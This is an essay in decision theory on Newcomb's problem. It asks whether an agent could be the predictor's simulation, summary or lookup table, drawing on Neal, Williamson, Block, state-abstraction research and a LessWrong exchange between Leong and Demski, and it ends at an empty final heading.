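One-boxing stays ahead as long as sⁿ is above 1/1000. If the simulation fails one check in a hundred, the agent should still take one box after seeing 687 checks pass. If it fails half of them, the limit is nine. Suppose an agent multiplies large numbers on a calculator and tests the answers by casting out nines, a check that a made-up product passes about one time in nine. After three passes, its credence that it is in a simulation with made-up answers is 1 in 730. After four, it is 1 in 6,562, which is low enough to take both boxes, so the predictor would do better to compute the real products.

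The predictor has a strong incentive to make its simulation pass the agent's checks, for the same reason that it couldn't leave out an itch that would sway the agent. Consider an agent that plans to take both boxes if every check passes and one box if any check fails. Whenever the simulation fails a check, the simulated agent takes one box and the predictor puts in the million. The real agent, whose checks all pass, then takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000, so the prediction was wrong. If the predictor is known to be right 9,999 times in 10,000 about people with this plan, its simulations can fail a check at most once in 10,000, and passing the checks should hardly move these people's credence that they are simulated from one half. This requires a record for people with this plan specifically, because errors about a few rare checkers would hardly change an average over everyone.

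One commenter on the LessWrong post expects that astronomers would eventually notice something odd if the sources of cosmic rays ran on approximate physics. Another replies that the simulators could detect an attempt to analyse coarse data and generate something consistent, or pause the simulation while they fixed it. A third says that engineers refine an ordinary simulation by running it coarsely, estimating where the coarseness caused the largest errors, adding detail there and running it again. A predictor can do this too, but it should avoid Bostrom's other remedy of editing brains, because removing a thought from the agent's mind changes the deliberation the predictor is trying to forecast.

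Filling in details on demand gets harder as observations accumulate, since each new observation has to agree with all the earlier ones. Suppose the agent bumps a drawer, hears a rattle, and opens the drawer an hour later. The predictor can leave the contents unspecified until then, but whatever it fills in has to be the right size and material to have made that sound. Simulating a key from the start may well be easier. A convincing world therefore has to contain some things that the agent hasn't looked at, though there won't be many in one room over one hour.

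An invented detail can also be consistent with the rest of the simulation but differ from the real room. That difference need not tell the agent whether it is simulated. In his 2006 paper, Neal discusses a woman who wakes on Monday and perhaps again on Tuesday, with no memory on Tuesday of having woken before. A fly may crawl up the wall on one day and down on the other, so her experiences are not identical. But she doesn't know which way the fly goes on which day, so watching it doesn't tell her what day it is. Similarly, if the real coin lands heads and the simulated one tails, the two agents have slightly different evidence, but neither can tell from its coin which one it is. The predictor can therefore invent details like the fly's path, but it has to reproduce a letter in the agent's pocket correctly if the agent remembers writing it.

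### What a deceived copy doesn't know

This reasoning fails if a person's evidence is what she knows, as Williamson argues in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), since nobody can know something false. A partial world makes more of the copy's beliefs false than a complete one would. For example, the real agent and the copy both believe that there is a corridor outside the door, but the copy is wrong because the predictor never supplied one. If the real agent knows about the corridor, her evidence rules out her being the copy, just as knowing that she has hands would. The copy can't rule out being the real agent, because everything the copy knows is compatible with that.

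The copy loses less evidence than a brain that has spent its whole life in a vat. The predictor recently took the copy's memories from someone who had acquired them in the normal way, so the copy arguably still knows that Paris is the capital of France. But it lacks knowledge of its own body, the room and the corridor, and one missing fact is enough for the objection.

It is doubtful that the real agent still knows about the corridor once she learns how the predictor works. The philosopher Alvin Goldman described a driver who looks at a real barn in a district full of painted barn fronts. Many philosophers deny that the driver knows it is a barn, because he would have believed the same of any of the fronts. The agent's position is similar, because one of the two choosers who seem to remember a corridor is wrong. A defender of the objection can reply that the driver could easily have been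 looking at a painted front, but a human agent could not easily have been a computer program.

The objection is more convincing if the agent only suspects that the predictor uses a simulation. People know ordinary facts despite small chances of error. An agent who thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the predictor's model contains anyone may still know that there is a corridor outside. On Williamson's view, her credence that she is the simulation may then be zero, rather than the 0.005 that was enough for one-boxing.

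But she can't use this evidence to get rich. Her copy is just as sure of the corridor, concludes that it is the real agent and takes both boxes, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty. Williamson can accept this, since he holds that people aren't always in a position to know what their evidence is. On his view, the copy has made a mistake it couldn't detect, while the real agent reasons correctly and gets $1,000.

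## A decision process that is told what it sees

If a predictor places a simulated mind in a convincing room, it also has to simulate how that mind perceives the room. Much of the brain's work is turning light and sound into the recognition of things. In Newcomb's problem, the result may be a thought as simple as "two boxes, one of them transparent". The predictor can skip this processing and give the thought directly to the part of the model that decides. The thought takes 272 bits as plain text, while the senses may deliver hundreds of billions of bits in an hour.

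The deciding part of the model may still reason as the agent does, weighing the $1,000 against the million and considering whether it is in a model, but it is given a summary of what the agent sees and has never seen the boxes itself. The model will predict well as long as the summary leaves out nothing that would change the choice. Whether the agent could be the model depends on how much of what the agent sees counts as its evidence.

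### Summaries that preserve the choice

Let o be an observation, meaning everything the agent takes in by looking around. Let S(o) be the summary of it and C(o) the agent's choice. The summary is *choice-preserving* for that agent if, for any two observations,

S(o₁) = S(o₂) implies C(o₁) = C(o₂)

In other words, if two observations get the same summary, the agent makes the same choice on both. For an agent that randomises, C(o) is the probability of taking one box. The summary "Two boxes, one of them transparent" is choice-preserving for someone who pays attention to nothing else, but not for someone who takes one box in the morning and both in the afternoon, because her choice also depends on the time of day.

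A complete description of the room is choice-preserving for every agent but achieves no compression. The shortest choice-preserving summary would sort observations into those on which the agent takes one box and those on which it takes both, but the predictor would have to know the choice already to write it. The definition guarantees that someone who knows the agent's habits could determine the choice from the summary, but not that the agent's own reasoning, starting from the summary, would reach that choice.

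The same difficulty arises in reinforcement learning, where programs use rewards to learn which acts to take. A program learns faster if it ignores irrelevant features of its situation, and a rule for ignoring them is called a *state abstraction*. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) classifies these rules by what they preserve. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a problem in which the reward for an act and the chances of what happens next depend only on the present situation and the act. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same researchers, summarises the results. In the table below, the value of an act is the total reward the program can expect after taking it.

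| What situations must share before the rule merges them | Does planning with the merged situations find the best policy? |
|---|---|
| Immediate rewards and chances of what comes next | Yes |
| The value of every act under every policy | Yes |
| The value of every act, if the program acts optimally afterwards | Yes |
| The best act and its value | Yes |
| The best act only | Not always |

The rules get weaker down the table and allow more merging. Walsh and colleagues illustrate this with a program that moves around a grid and can raise two numbers, a "colour" and a "counter". The rule that preserves the value of every act must keep the colour, because raising it costs more when it is already high. The rule that preserves only the best act and its value can keep just the two coordinates. The weakest rule keeps just the horizontal coordinate, and planning with that alone gives a policy that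 isn't the best.

A simpler case shows why the weakest rule fails. A woman in a hallway must choose between two doors. The left door leads to a room with a box containing $10, and the right door leads to a room with a box containing $2. Someone has taped a $1 coin to the right door. In either room her best act is to open the box, so the summary "a room with a box" preserves the best act. But if she plans with this summary, both doors seem to lead to the same room, so she goes right for the coin and ends up with $3 instead of $10.

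The weakest rule corresponds to a choice-preserving summary, except that it preserves the best act instead of the agent's actual choice. Cao and Zhou (2024) write in *Decision-Centered Abstractions via Orthogonal Estimation of Difference-of-Q Functions* that this rule answers "only the representation question", which is whether an optimal policy can be written in terms of the summary. A predictor that runs the agent's reasoning on a summary also needs that reasoning to reach the choice the agent makes when it observes its situation directly.

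Cao and Zhou propose preserving the difference in value between acts, which takes less information than the values themselves but still shows how much value a wrong choice would lose. They warn that planning with their summaries alone can still go wrong over several steps, but for a single choice the difference is all the agent needs. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows CDT and is certain of being real gains $1,000 by taking both boxes, however likely the million is to be there, so its summary can leave out everything that bears on whether the million is there. For an agent that might be the model, the difference also depends on c, its credence in being the model, so its summary has to include anything that would move c across the threshold of 1/1001.

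Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* that exact rules of this kind have little use where no two situations are quite alike, and they study rules that merge situations that are merely similar. Exact rules have the same problem here, because nobody sees exactly the same room twice. A predictor can tolerate some error too. If reasoning from the summary misjudges the value of each act by at most e, the choice stays the same whenever the true difference is more than 2e. With c at one half the difference is $499,500, so the estimate for each act could be wrong by nearly $250,000 and the prediction would still be right. When c is close to 1/1001, the two acts have nearly equal value, so even a small error could make the prediction wrong.

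### What counts as the agent's evidence

The agent sees the grain of the wood and a smear on the glass, while the model receives only a sentence describing the scene. On one view, this difference is enough to show that the agent isn't in the model. Under the requirement of total evidence, a person's beliefs should take account of all her evidence, including details that don't affect her plans. Neal's 2006 paper takes its title from a strict version, in which people condition on everything they remember. The agent's evidence then includes the smear, and since nothing in the model has seen a smear, c is zero.

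The agent learns more from the smear than the woman in Neal's example learned from the fly on the wall, because she didn't know which way it crawled on which day. The agent facing the boxes knows that the model has no visual detail at all, so seeing any detail is enough to rule out being the copy. Elga's rule doesn't help the one-boxer either, because it requires equal credence only between individuals whose states feel just the same. If the copy were a whole mind in a partial world, the agent could rule out being the copy only on a view like Williamson's, where evidence is knowledge. Here the agent can rule it out even if evidence is just how things seem.

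The opposite position is that an agent is located wherever her *coarse experience* occurs, meaning the part of her experience that she takes in and retains. The argument for this starts with two worlds that differ by one photon, which never reaches the agent's eye. Nothing in her evidence favours either world. If the photon does reach her eye in one of them, she sees a faint red flash, but once she has completely forgotten it, she again can't tell which world she is in. The last step concerns a fact that she remembers but isn't thinking about, such as the number of countries in the world. Her present thoughts would be the same if there were one country fewer, so if her present thoughts locate her, she is in both worlds until she recalls the number. By the same reasoning, an agent busy comparing sums of money is thinking only that there are two boxes and that one is transparent, and this thought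 also occurs in the model.

The last step is weak because failing to think about a fact, unlike forgetting it, doesn't remove evidence. A woman absorbed in a crossword isn't thinking of her own name, but she still has plenty of evidence about who she is. Likewise, the agent with the boxes can look at the smear whenever it wants.

Even forgetting changes less than the coarse view suggests. Suppose a guard tells one of a hundred identical prisoners that she will be shot in the morning, and she takes a drug that makes her forget it. She can now reasonably put her chance of being shot at one in a hundred, but she is still the prisoner the guard picked. A defender of the coarse view may reply that if nothing in a person's experience settles which of two things she is, there is no fact about which one she is. That is more plausible for worlds that differ by a photon than for prisoners in separate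 cells. The causal argument for one-boxing doesn't need this claim, because it requires only that the agent be uncertain about which chooser it is. An agent who can see a smear doesn't have that uncertainty, though the prisoner does once she has forgotten.

The gap between the summary and the agent's evidence is smaller for some agents than for others. Someone who plays Newcomb's problem by post might know about the boxes only from a letter with the sentence "two boxes, one of them transparent". A model that receives this sentence has all her information about the boxes. But she also feels the paper and hears the traffic outside, so for a human being, a summary can include all the evidence about the problem without all the evidence about who she is.

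Cooper and colleagues have a different reason for not requiring the two choosers to have the same observations. They consider twins in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The twins reason alike, so each expects the other to do what she does. But if they wear differently coloured shoes, and each may identify only with someone with the same observations, neither can think that she might be the other. According to CDT, both should then betray, although each would have liked to commit beforehand to cooperating.

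The example shows that shoe colour can matter to a causal decision theorist even if it is irrelevant to how the twins reason about the game. It doesn't show that a twin who sees red shoes, and knows her sister's are blue, has any doubt about who she is. The argument works back from the choice that would have been good to the belief that would justify it. This suits the paper's aim of finding beliefs that lead CDT to such choices, but it gives the twin no evidence for the belief. If neither twin knew who wore which colour, the shoes would be like the fly, and each twin could be uncertain about who she is.

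### Scratches on the box

Suppose an agent who follows CDT wants the money to go to a hospital, whether the agent is the real chooser or the predictor's model. It knows that the predictor runs the agent's reasoning on the summary "two boxes, one of them transparent", and starts with a credence of one half that it is the model. Then it notices scratches on the opaque box. It reasons that a model would see no scratches, concludes that it is real, and takes both boxes.

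The model has no scratches to reason from. Its credence that it is a model stays at one half or rises, so it takes one box. The predictor puts in the million, and the agent leaves with $1,001,000. The prediction was wrong because the scratches were part of the *decision-relevant process*. The summary treated scratched and unmarked boxes as the same, but the agent's choice depends on which it sees, so the summary wasn't choice-preserving for this agent.

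The scratches, like the itch in the agent's foot, matter only because this agent uses them to tell itself apart from the model. So to list the relevant details, the predictor has to consider both what the agent cares about and what it believes about the predictor's methods.

The predictor can correct the error by adding the words "you see fine detail" to the summary, without drawing any scratches. The model then reasons as the agent did and concludes, this time falsely, that it is real. It takes both boxes, so the prediction is now right.

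| Summary | What the model concludes | What the model takes | What the real agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Two boxes, one of them transparent" | It may be the model | One box | $1,001,000 |
| The same, with "you see fine detail" | It is real | Both boxes | $1,000 |

### A belief about evidence

With the longer summary, the agent and the model both believe that they see fine detail, but only the agent sees any. Like the model, a dreamer can be sure that she is reading a page of small print even though there are no particular words on it.

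On the total-evidence view, the model shares the agent's belief about its evidence but not the evidence itself, so the agent is right to conclude that it is real and the model is wrong to conclude the same. Many philosophers treat dreams this way, holding that a person who is awake can know that she is awake, even though she sometimes dreams that she is.

The alternative is that a detail can count as evidence for a decision only by way of the beliefs it produces. The agent's reasoning starts from "I see fine detail", and this is exactly where the model's reasoning starts. Let t be the agent's probability that the predictor's summary produces this belief in the model. If the agent began with a credence of one half and conditions only on having the belief, it should now have

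c = t / (1 + t)

One-boxing is better if t is above one in a thousand, as with a single check on the surroundings. A reliable predictor that runs the agent's reasoning has to make t high. If the predictor used some other method, the agent would have to ask whether there was any model it could be in.

The predictor can't drop the words even if the agent responds to this argument by taking one box. The agent takes one box because it thinks the model may share its belief. If the agent learned that the predictor had gone back to the shorter summary, t would be zero and the scratches would again be a reason to take both boxes.

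The agent might count the scratches so that it has more than a conviction to go on. If it finds five, the model's reasoning must also contain a number. The predictor can choose any number as long as neither the agent nor the model acts on it, and if the agent doesn't know which number the model got, finding five doesn't show that it is real. But the predictor is now supplying detail it hoped to leave out. It could avoid this by adding "you have counted the scratches and are satisfied", which would give the model the belief without the counting. An agent that inspects its surroundings therefore pushes the predictor towards either simulating perception or planting more false beliefs.

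The total-evidence view seems right about the difference between the two. Seeing five scratches is more than believing that one has seen some, and the agent can go back and trace each one with a finger. But the agent should take both boxes only if c, its credence in being the model, is below 1/1001. Suppose it gives a 1 percent chance to the view that only beliefs count, on which c would be one half. Averaging over the two views makes c 0.005, so it should take one box. A defender of total evidence can object to the averaging, because on the total-evidence view the scratches rule out being the model whatever the agent thinks about theories of evidence. The disagreement is then about whether doubts about what evidence is should affect what one believes on the evidence.

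### When both boxes are transparent

In another version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, so the agent can see whether the million is there. The predictor puts the million in only if it expects that the agent would take only that box if it saw the money there. EDT's usual reason for one-boxing doesn't apply here. An agent that sees the million and is sure of being real expects to get $1,000,000 if it takes one box and $1,001,000 if it takes both.

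The predictor has to find out what the agent would do on seeing the million, before deciding whether the agent will ever see it. In the ordinary version, the predictor could leave the contents of a simulated box unspecified. When the agent can see into the box, the summary given to the decision process has to include "there is a million dollars in the second box", whether or not this ever becomes true. A predictor that simulated perception would have to show the simulated agent the banknotes. If the agent might decide by whether a serial number is odd, the predictor would need to use the serial numbers of the real notes.

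In an extension of a framework that otherwise leaves out observations, Cooper and colleagues let a policy assign probabilities to acts separately for each observation. The forecast here depends only on the probabilities for the observation "the million is there". An agent that sees an empty box knows that it is real, since no model is told that the box is empty, and may as well take the $1,000.

Suppose the predictor never errs, and set aside for now whether a model that receives a summary can share the agent's evidence. If the agent's policy is to take one box on seeing the million, both the model and the real agent have that observation, and c is one half. A model that takes one box brings about a payout of $1,000,000 instead of the $1,000 the real agent would take from beside an empty box. The causal advantage of one-boxing is therefore

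0.5 × $999,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,000

If the policy is to take both boxes, the model takes both, the predictor leaves the second box empty, and no real agent sees the million. Cooper and colleagues call a theory of self-locating belief *fanciful* if it can give credence to a situation that has no chance of occurring under the agent's policy. On any theory that isn't fanciful, a chooser that has this policy and seems to see the million must be certain that it is the model. But then it does better to take one box, because that will cause the predictor to put the million in. A causal decision theorist therefore has a reason to change its mind if it expects to take both boxes, but not if it expects to take one.

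This argument assumes that the model's observation counts as the same as the agent's. An agent that holds the total-evidence view will conclude that it must be real because it sees the notes in fine detail. But if the predictor's summary includes "you see fine detail", the model will produce the same conclusion and take both boxes, so the real agent will find the second box empty.

Suppose the predictor runs models of 1,000 agents that reason this way, all 1,000 models take both boxes, and the predictor makes a rare mistake and fills one agent's box. 1,001 choosers are then convinced that they see a million dollars in fine detail, and 1,000 of them are wrong. The one real agent among them does see the money, and on the total-evidence view this evidence shows that it is real. It is in much the same position as Goldman's driver looking at the only real barn among a thousand painted fronts,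 except that the agent knows how many of the others are false.

If the predictor simply looks up what an agent of this kind does on seeing a million dollars, that observation never occurs, either in reality or in a model, for an agent that would take both boxes.

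## A list of choices with no deliberation behind it

A *policy* assigns a choice, or a probability for each choice, to every situation an agent may face. A predictor that looks up a choice uses a *compressed policy*, a table or fitted function that reproduces the agent's choices without its reasoning. If the predictor knows exactly what the agent will observe, it needs only one entry. For Newcomb's problem, that entry is a single bit, 1 for taking one box and 0 for taking both.

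The table has to be longer if the predictor doesn't know what the agent will observe. Suppose the choice may depend on k yes-or-no observations, such as whether it is morning and whether there are scratches on the box. The table then needs 2^k entries, one for each combination of observations. That is 1,024 entries for ten observations, about a million for twenty, and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300. But once the predictor finds out which combination the agent faces, it needs only the entry for that combination.

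A fitted function takes less space. The predictor could give each observation a weight, add up the weights of those that hold, and forecast one-boxing if the sum exceeds a threshold. Twenty observations then need 21 numbers instead of a million entries. But some policies don't fit this form, such as one-boxing if exactly one of two observations holds. Each weight would have to exceed the threshold without their sum exceeding it. When neither observation holds, the sum is zero and the agent takes both boxes, so the threshold can't be negative. If two numbers each exceed a threshold of zero or more, their sum does too, so no weights will work.

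### Aunt Bertha's machine

The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes the best-known table of this kind. A team of programmers considers every string of sentences that people could type in an hour and keeps those in which one party always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, the programmers imagine how a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would respond. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored strings that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the person answers, the machine looks for strings that begin with all three sentences, and so on until the hour is up.

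The machine can reply sensibly to anything anyone types, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and credits the programmers with any wit in its answers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, so two systems could respond alike in every possible situation even though only one of them thinks.

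Nobody could build the machine. Block puts the number of strings at 10^1500. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar estimate in *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), where "GLUT" stands for "giant lookup table", and so does McDermott in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013).

| What the table covers | Entries |
|---|---|
| One known situation | 1 |
| Twenty yes-or-no observations | 1,048,576 |
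| One remark of up to 500 characters, mostly common words (McDermott) | 3.3 × 10^367 |
| Twenty remarks of ten words, from a vocabulary of 850 (Yudkowsky) | 7.6 × 10^585 |
| An hour's conversation, about 100 sentences (Block) | 10^1500 |

Block replies that his example only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly. A Newcomb predictor has a much easier task than Block's programmers, since it needs Aunt Bertha's answer to only one question.

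If someone describes Newcomb's problem to the machine and asks how many boxes it would take, the machine prints whatever Aunt Bertha would have typed. If she would have added that she can't tell whether she is in a simulation, the machine prints that too, using the same kind of search it would use for a remark about the weather. Nothing in the search is uncertain about where it is. The machine therefore matches Aunt Bertha's output in every possible conversation without sharing her evidence. If she knows that the predictor has only ever had a table, and that nobody ran a model of her to make it, her credence c that she is in the predictor's model should be zero.

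### Where the answers came from

A table that matches a person this well would be an extraordinary coincidence unless something explained the match. Yudkowsky argues that tracing the explanation back usually leads to a conscious mind. If someone computed the table from a specification of a brain, the computation was conscious, and the finished table is like a phone that passes on someone else's speech. If someone picked the table from a vast bin of random ones because it matched a human, whatever recognised the match was probably conscious. He accepts that a table drawn by pure chance would have no mind behind it, and thinks it wouldn't be conscious.

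McDermott reaches a similar conclusion about tables that people write. He starts with an actor who plays Aunt Bertha live. He then imagines about 10^367 tiny actors, each of whom records a reply to one possible remark before anyone makes it. The actors work two remarks ahead, then three, until they have recorded the whole conversation tree in advance. The person typing doesn't clearly stop communicating with the actors at any stage, so McDermott treats the finished table as a recording of the actors' mental states.

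For Newcomb's problem, it matters whether the table is *compiled* or *fitted*. The predictor compiles a table by running the agent's decision process on each observation and writing down the choice, and fits one by looking for a pattern in choices that someone has already made.

If the table was compiled from runs of the agent, the agent may be in one of them. Suppose the predictor runs a full simulation of the agent facing the boxes, records "one box", and consults the record a week later. The simulated choice still causes the predictor to put in the million, as it would have if the predictor had acted at once. If the run shares the agent's evidence, c is one half. Runs with other observations don't lower c, because the agent can see that it isn't in them.

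After a long delay, an agent and a run based on its earlier state may no longer share the same evidence. A woman of forty remembers twenty years that were not available to a run based on her brain at twenty, so she can tell that she isn't in that run. A program that always starts from the same state gains no such memories, so the age of the table doesn't matter.

The predictor can also use one run for many forecasts. Suppose it runs a program once and uses the answer to fill boxes for N real copies, none of which can tell itself from the others or from the run. If each of the N + 1 choosers gets equal credence, c is 1/(N + 1), which falls below 1/1001 when N is more than 1,000. But the choice made in the run now fills N boxes. For an agent who wants as much money as possible to go to a hospital, one-boxing is better if

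1/(N + 1) × N × $1,000,000 > N/(N + 1) × $1,000

Dividing both sides by N/(N + 1) leaves $1,000,000 > $1,000, so the number of copies makes no difference. An agent who cares about only one payout gets no such compensation.

A fitted table also has deliberation behind it, but the agent can usually rule out that her current deliberation is part of it. Suppose a woman has one-boxed in twenty earlier games with smaller sums, and the predictor expects her to do it again. Each entry in its record came from a real decision she made. But she remembers making those decisions, and the present one involves different sums, so she knows she isn't making any of them now, and her c is zero.

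Forgetting could change this. Suppose the predictor had her play the same game last week, recorded her choice, and gave her a drug that erased the memory. If she can't tell which week it is, she is about 50% confident that her present choice will determine the forecast. This gives her the same causal reason to take one box as a computer simulation would.

If she expects to play again, she also has an ordinary causal reason to one-box, because the predictor will use today's choice to forecast her next one. If the predictor always predicts that she will repeat her last choice, leaving the $1,000 today puts a million in the box next time. This reason disappears in the last game, and it doesn't depend on her being unsure who or when she is.

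A fitted function may even predict choices in situations nobody has faced. For example, engineers can train a small AI model to imitate a larger one and then ask it a new question. In that case, there may have been no earlier chooser with the agent's evidence.

An agent may know that the predictor has a table but not how the table was made. CDT recommends taking one box even when c is very small, so it still does if the agent thinks there is more than about a 0.2 percent chance that the table came from a run that shares its evidence.

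### A box that always outputs "true"

So far the table's history has mattered because it can show whether a chooser with the agent's evidence ever existed. Another view is that any model counts if its output depends on the agent's choice in the right way, even if nothing in it thinks. Chris Leong and Abram Demski debated this on LessWrong under Leong's question *Would Solving Logical Counterfactuals Solve Anthropics?* A logical counterfactual concerns what would follow if a computation gave a different output than it actually does. Anthropics is reasoning that takes account of one's own existence and of which observer one might be.

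Demski first answered that an agent facing transparent boxes has to question whether it is in a simulation. Leong objected that a predictor might foresee someone's choice from high-level properties without creating anything conscious. Demski replied that all that matters for decision theory is whether a model is "detailed enough to create a logical dependence on your behavior". He was inclined to use the same test for which things an agent might be. A simulation of the agent and a chain of reasoning about it would then both be instances of the agent if they predicted its choices equally well.

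He thought it simpler to have one notion than two that serve the same purpose. He compared a robot that assigns probabilities to being each of several instances with one that assigns each instance a degree of concern. He argued that if all their calculations agree, the two robots run equivalent code and differ only in a programmer's comment. Leong wanted a theory that could accept a list of conscious beings from any account of consciousness. Demski imagined writing the theory as a software library and doubted that the rest of the code would use such a list.

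Leong then proposed a box that only outputs "true". If someone reliable tells you that it will give the same answer as you, your answer and the box's are linked. Leong argued that, on Demski's view, the box would then be you. Someone else in a completely different situation could be linked to the same box, so the box would have the experiences of two people at once.

Demski gave up the claim that the box itself must contain you. He defended a weaker claim, that anything linked to you in this way has you somewhere in its computation, counting its past. A transcript of your conversation has you in its past, since you had to speak before anyone could write your words down. Leong answered that the box has no such past. The person who told you about the match, not the box, had to know something about you.

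Demski asked how anyone could reliably make the box's output match yours. If a predictor simulates you and then selects a box with the same output, the selection process contains a copy of you. If the box matches only by chance and you trust it anyway, you have a poor picture of the world. Leong suggested that you might check the predictor only through a trustworthy intermediary, so that you never see the code that selects the box.

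Demski himself then described a harder case, in which a predictor you have good reason to trust tells you that the way you are about to turn your head corresponds perfectly to the orbit of a certain asteroid. The asteroid isn't computing anything about you. He suspected that the predictor would have predicted your movement first and then picked an asteroid to match, or an equation to connect the two. But once you know which asteroid it picked, turning your head the other way seems to be evidence that this asteroid has a different orbit, not that the predictor picked another one. Demski admitted that he found the case difficult and left open which kind of dependence requires a copy. He was willing to narrow the notion of dependence instead of widening the set of things one might be. Leong said he would be surprised if the two notions turned out to coincide.

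Narrowing it seems right. Two processes have *logical dependence* in the strict sense when their outputs agree because both compute the same thing, without either causing the other. For example, two calculators both show 56 for 7 × 8. Leong's box doesn't qualify, because it would output "true" whatever you decided. You have no more reason to think you are this box than to think you are a weathervane that points whichever way you turn. The box is also a problem for Cooper and colleagues' suggestion that an agent identify with anything sure to act as it does.

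Demski's weaker claim explains why reliable matches need explaining, but it isn't enough to show that you might now be in a past computation. The woman who has played twenty games is in the past of the predictor's table, yet she still knows which game she is playing. For all she knows, she could be in the earlier process only if it also shared her present evidence.

### Keeping the steps

An agent might still be in a compressed model if the model preserved enough of the agent's thinking. In the mailing-list post *Re: Implementation*, Hal (1999) reported an argument by the roboticist Hans Moravec that even a giant conversation table preserves enough. Moravec argued that a table made by putting every possible conversation to a conscious program would contain enough information to work out the program, so the two would be forms of the same thing. Hal was not convinced, because the table leaves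 out emotional states and the answers the program considered and rejected, and a secretive program might have thoughts that no conversation would bring out.

Moravec's argument depends on the table's enormous size, so it doesn't support locating an agent in a table with one entry. The entry "one box" could come from a careful calculation, a childhood maxim or a coin toss.

Research on *causal abstraction* gives a more exact account of what a simpler model keeps. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2019) compares a detailed causal model with a simpler one by considering what happens when someone intervenes to change a variable. Roughly, the simpler model is faithful if making the change in the detailed model, running it, and translating the outcome into simpler terms gives the same result as translating the change first and then running the simpler model.

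Consider an agent who follows EDT and reads that the predictor was right in n of its last 100 games. It decides in three steps:

1. It estimates the predictor's reliability as R = n/100.
2. It works out how much more one-boxing is worth, D = 2,000,000 × R − 1,001,000.
3. It takes one box if D is above zero, and otherwise takes both.

If n is 90, then R is 0.9, D is $799,000, and the agent takes one box. A spreadsheet with a cell for each step can model this, and so can a table with 101 answers, one for each n from 0 to 100. The two models give the same choice for every n, but they differ when someone interferes with the agent's reasoning partway through.

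| What happens | Agent | Spreadsheet | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record shows 90 | One box | One box | One box |
| The record shows 40 | Both | Both | Both |
| The record shows 90, but a slip of memory changes R to 0.4 | Both | Both | Has no R to change |
| The record shows 90, but a slip reverses the sign of D | Both | Both | Has no D to change |

If only the record may be changed, the table is a faithful abstraction too. It has two variables, the record and the choice, and relates them correctly. The spreadsheet also remains faithful when someone changes R or D, which is the sense in which it keeps the steps.

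Geiger, Lu, Icard and colleagues (2021) applied this kind of test to artificial neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They ran a network on two inputs, copied part of its internal state from one run into the other, and checked whether the output changed as a simpler model predicted. To test the agent above, one could copy the state that seems to hold R from a run where n is 40 into a run where n is 90. If that state holds R, the agent should switch to taking both boxes.

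The same test applies to McDermott's defence of the conversation table. He argues that any program that runs for a limited time passes through a limited number of states, and that automatic rules could turn a working model of a mind into a table of replies. If we would credit the original program with mental states, he thinks we should credit the table with them too. Each point in the table corresponds to the original program's state after a certain conversation, but nothing in the table corresponds to the steps between hearing a question and answering it. If the program starts thinking about how many boxes to take only after it is asked, the table leaves out the whole deliberation.

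A model can keep the agent's steps and still not share its evidence. The spreadsheet gets from the record to the choice the same way the agent does, but it contains only three numbers, so an agent with any other experience can rule out being a spreadsheet. It also has no cell for whether the agent might be in the model. An EDT agent can decide without considering that question, but a model that keeps all of a CDT agent's steps has to represent c in some way, whereas a table needs only the answer the agent reaches.

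Block thinks that even reproducing every step of an agent's reasoning would not be enough to produce a thinker. He imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body and moves a robot exactly as you would. He thinks that when you do philosophy, the computer is only calculating paths to mimic you. If he is right, the perfect simulation in Newcomb's problem contains nobody either. He offers this as an opinion, though, and a functionalist such as Neal would reply that the computer reproduces everything that makes you a thinker. The conversation table is a stronger example for Block because, unlike the particle computer, it leaves out the agent's reasoning.

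Some agents decide in few steps. A man who always follows the maxim "don't be greedy" may go straight from seeing the boxes to taking one, and a table with that single entry leaves out almost nothing of how he decides. He can still tell he isn't the table, because he can see the boxes.

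## Predictors that sort people into categories

A predictor can use only the group a person belongs to and how often people in that group take one box, which says less about the person than a table of their own choices would. Neal argues that someone could build such a predictor today, and that anyone who faces it should take both boxes. He is answering philosophers who regard Newcomb's problem as science fiction. One of them is Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) but holds that no real person has ever faced the problem or ever will.

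### The same accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers

In one of Neal's examples, 80 percent of people belong to a large group in which 5 percent take one box. The other 20 percent belong to a small group in which 55 percent do. Out of 1,000 people, that makes 40 one-boxers in the large group and 110 in the small one.

The obvious method is to predict whatever most of a person's group does, which means one-boxing for the small group and two-boxing for the large one. This method correctly predicts 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73.3 percent) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89.4 percent). Neal's version of the problem requires the same accuracy R for one-boxers and two-boxers. The predictor can achieve this by also predicting one-boxing for a random 13.9 percent of the large group. It then gets about six more one-boxers right and about 105 more two-boxers wrong, which makes its accuracy 77.0 percent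 for each. With these groups, no other way of randomising gives a higher accuracy that is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers.

Equal accuracy lowers the share of all forecasts that are right from 87 percent to 77 percent. A predictor that expected everyone to take both boxes would be right 85 percent of the time, but wrong about every one-boxer. With R at 0.77, far above the 0.5005 needed for EDT to favor one-boxing, one-boxing is worth $770,000 under EDT and two-boxing $231,000.

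To find out how often each group takes one box, Neal's unscrupulous predictor tells a sample of people that they are in a real Newcomb problem, bribes others to vouch for its record, and watches what the sample chooses. It can't just ask people about an imaginary game, because their answers may differ from what they would do in a real one. If it can't achieve the accuracy it claimed, it claims a lower one and tries again with new people. Twenty yes-or-no attributes would give it more than a million groups to sample, but a statistical model in which attributes interact only in pairs needs just 231 numbers.

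### What the participant must not know

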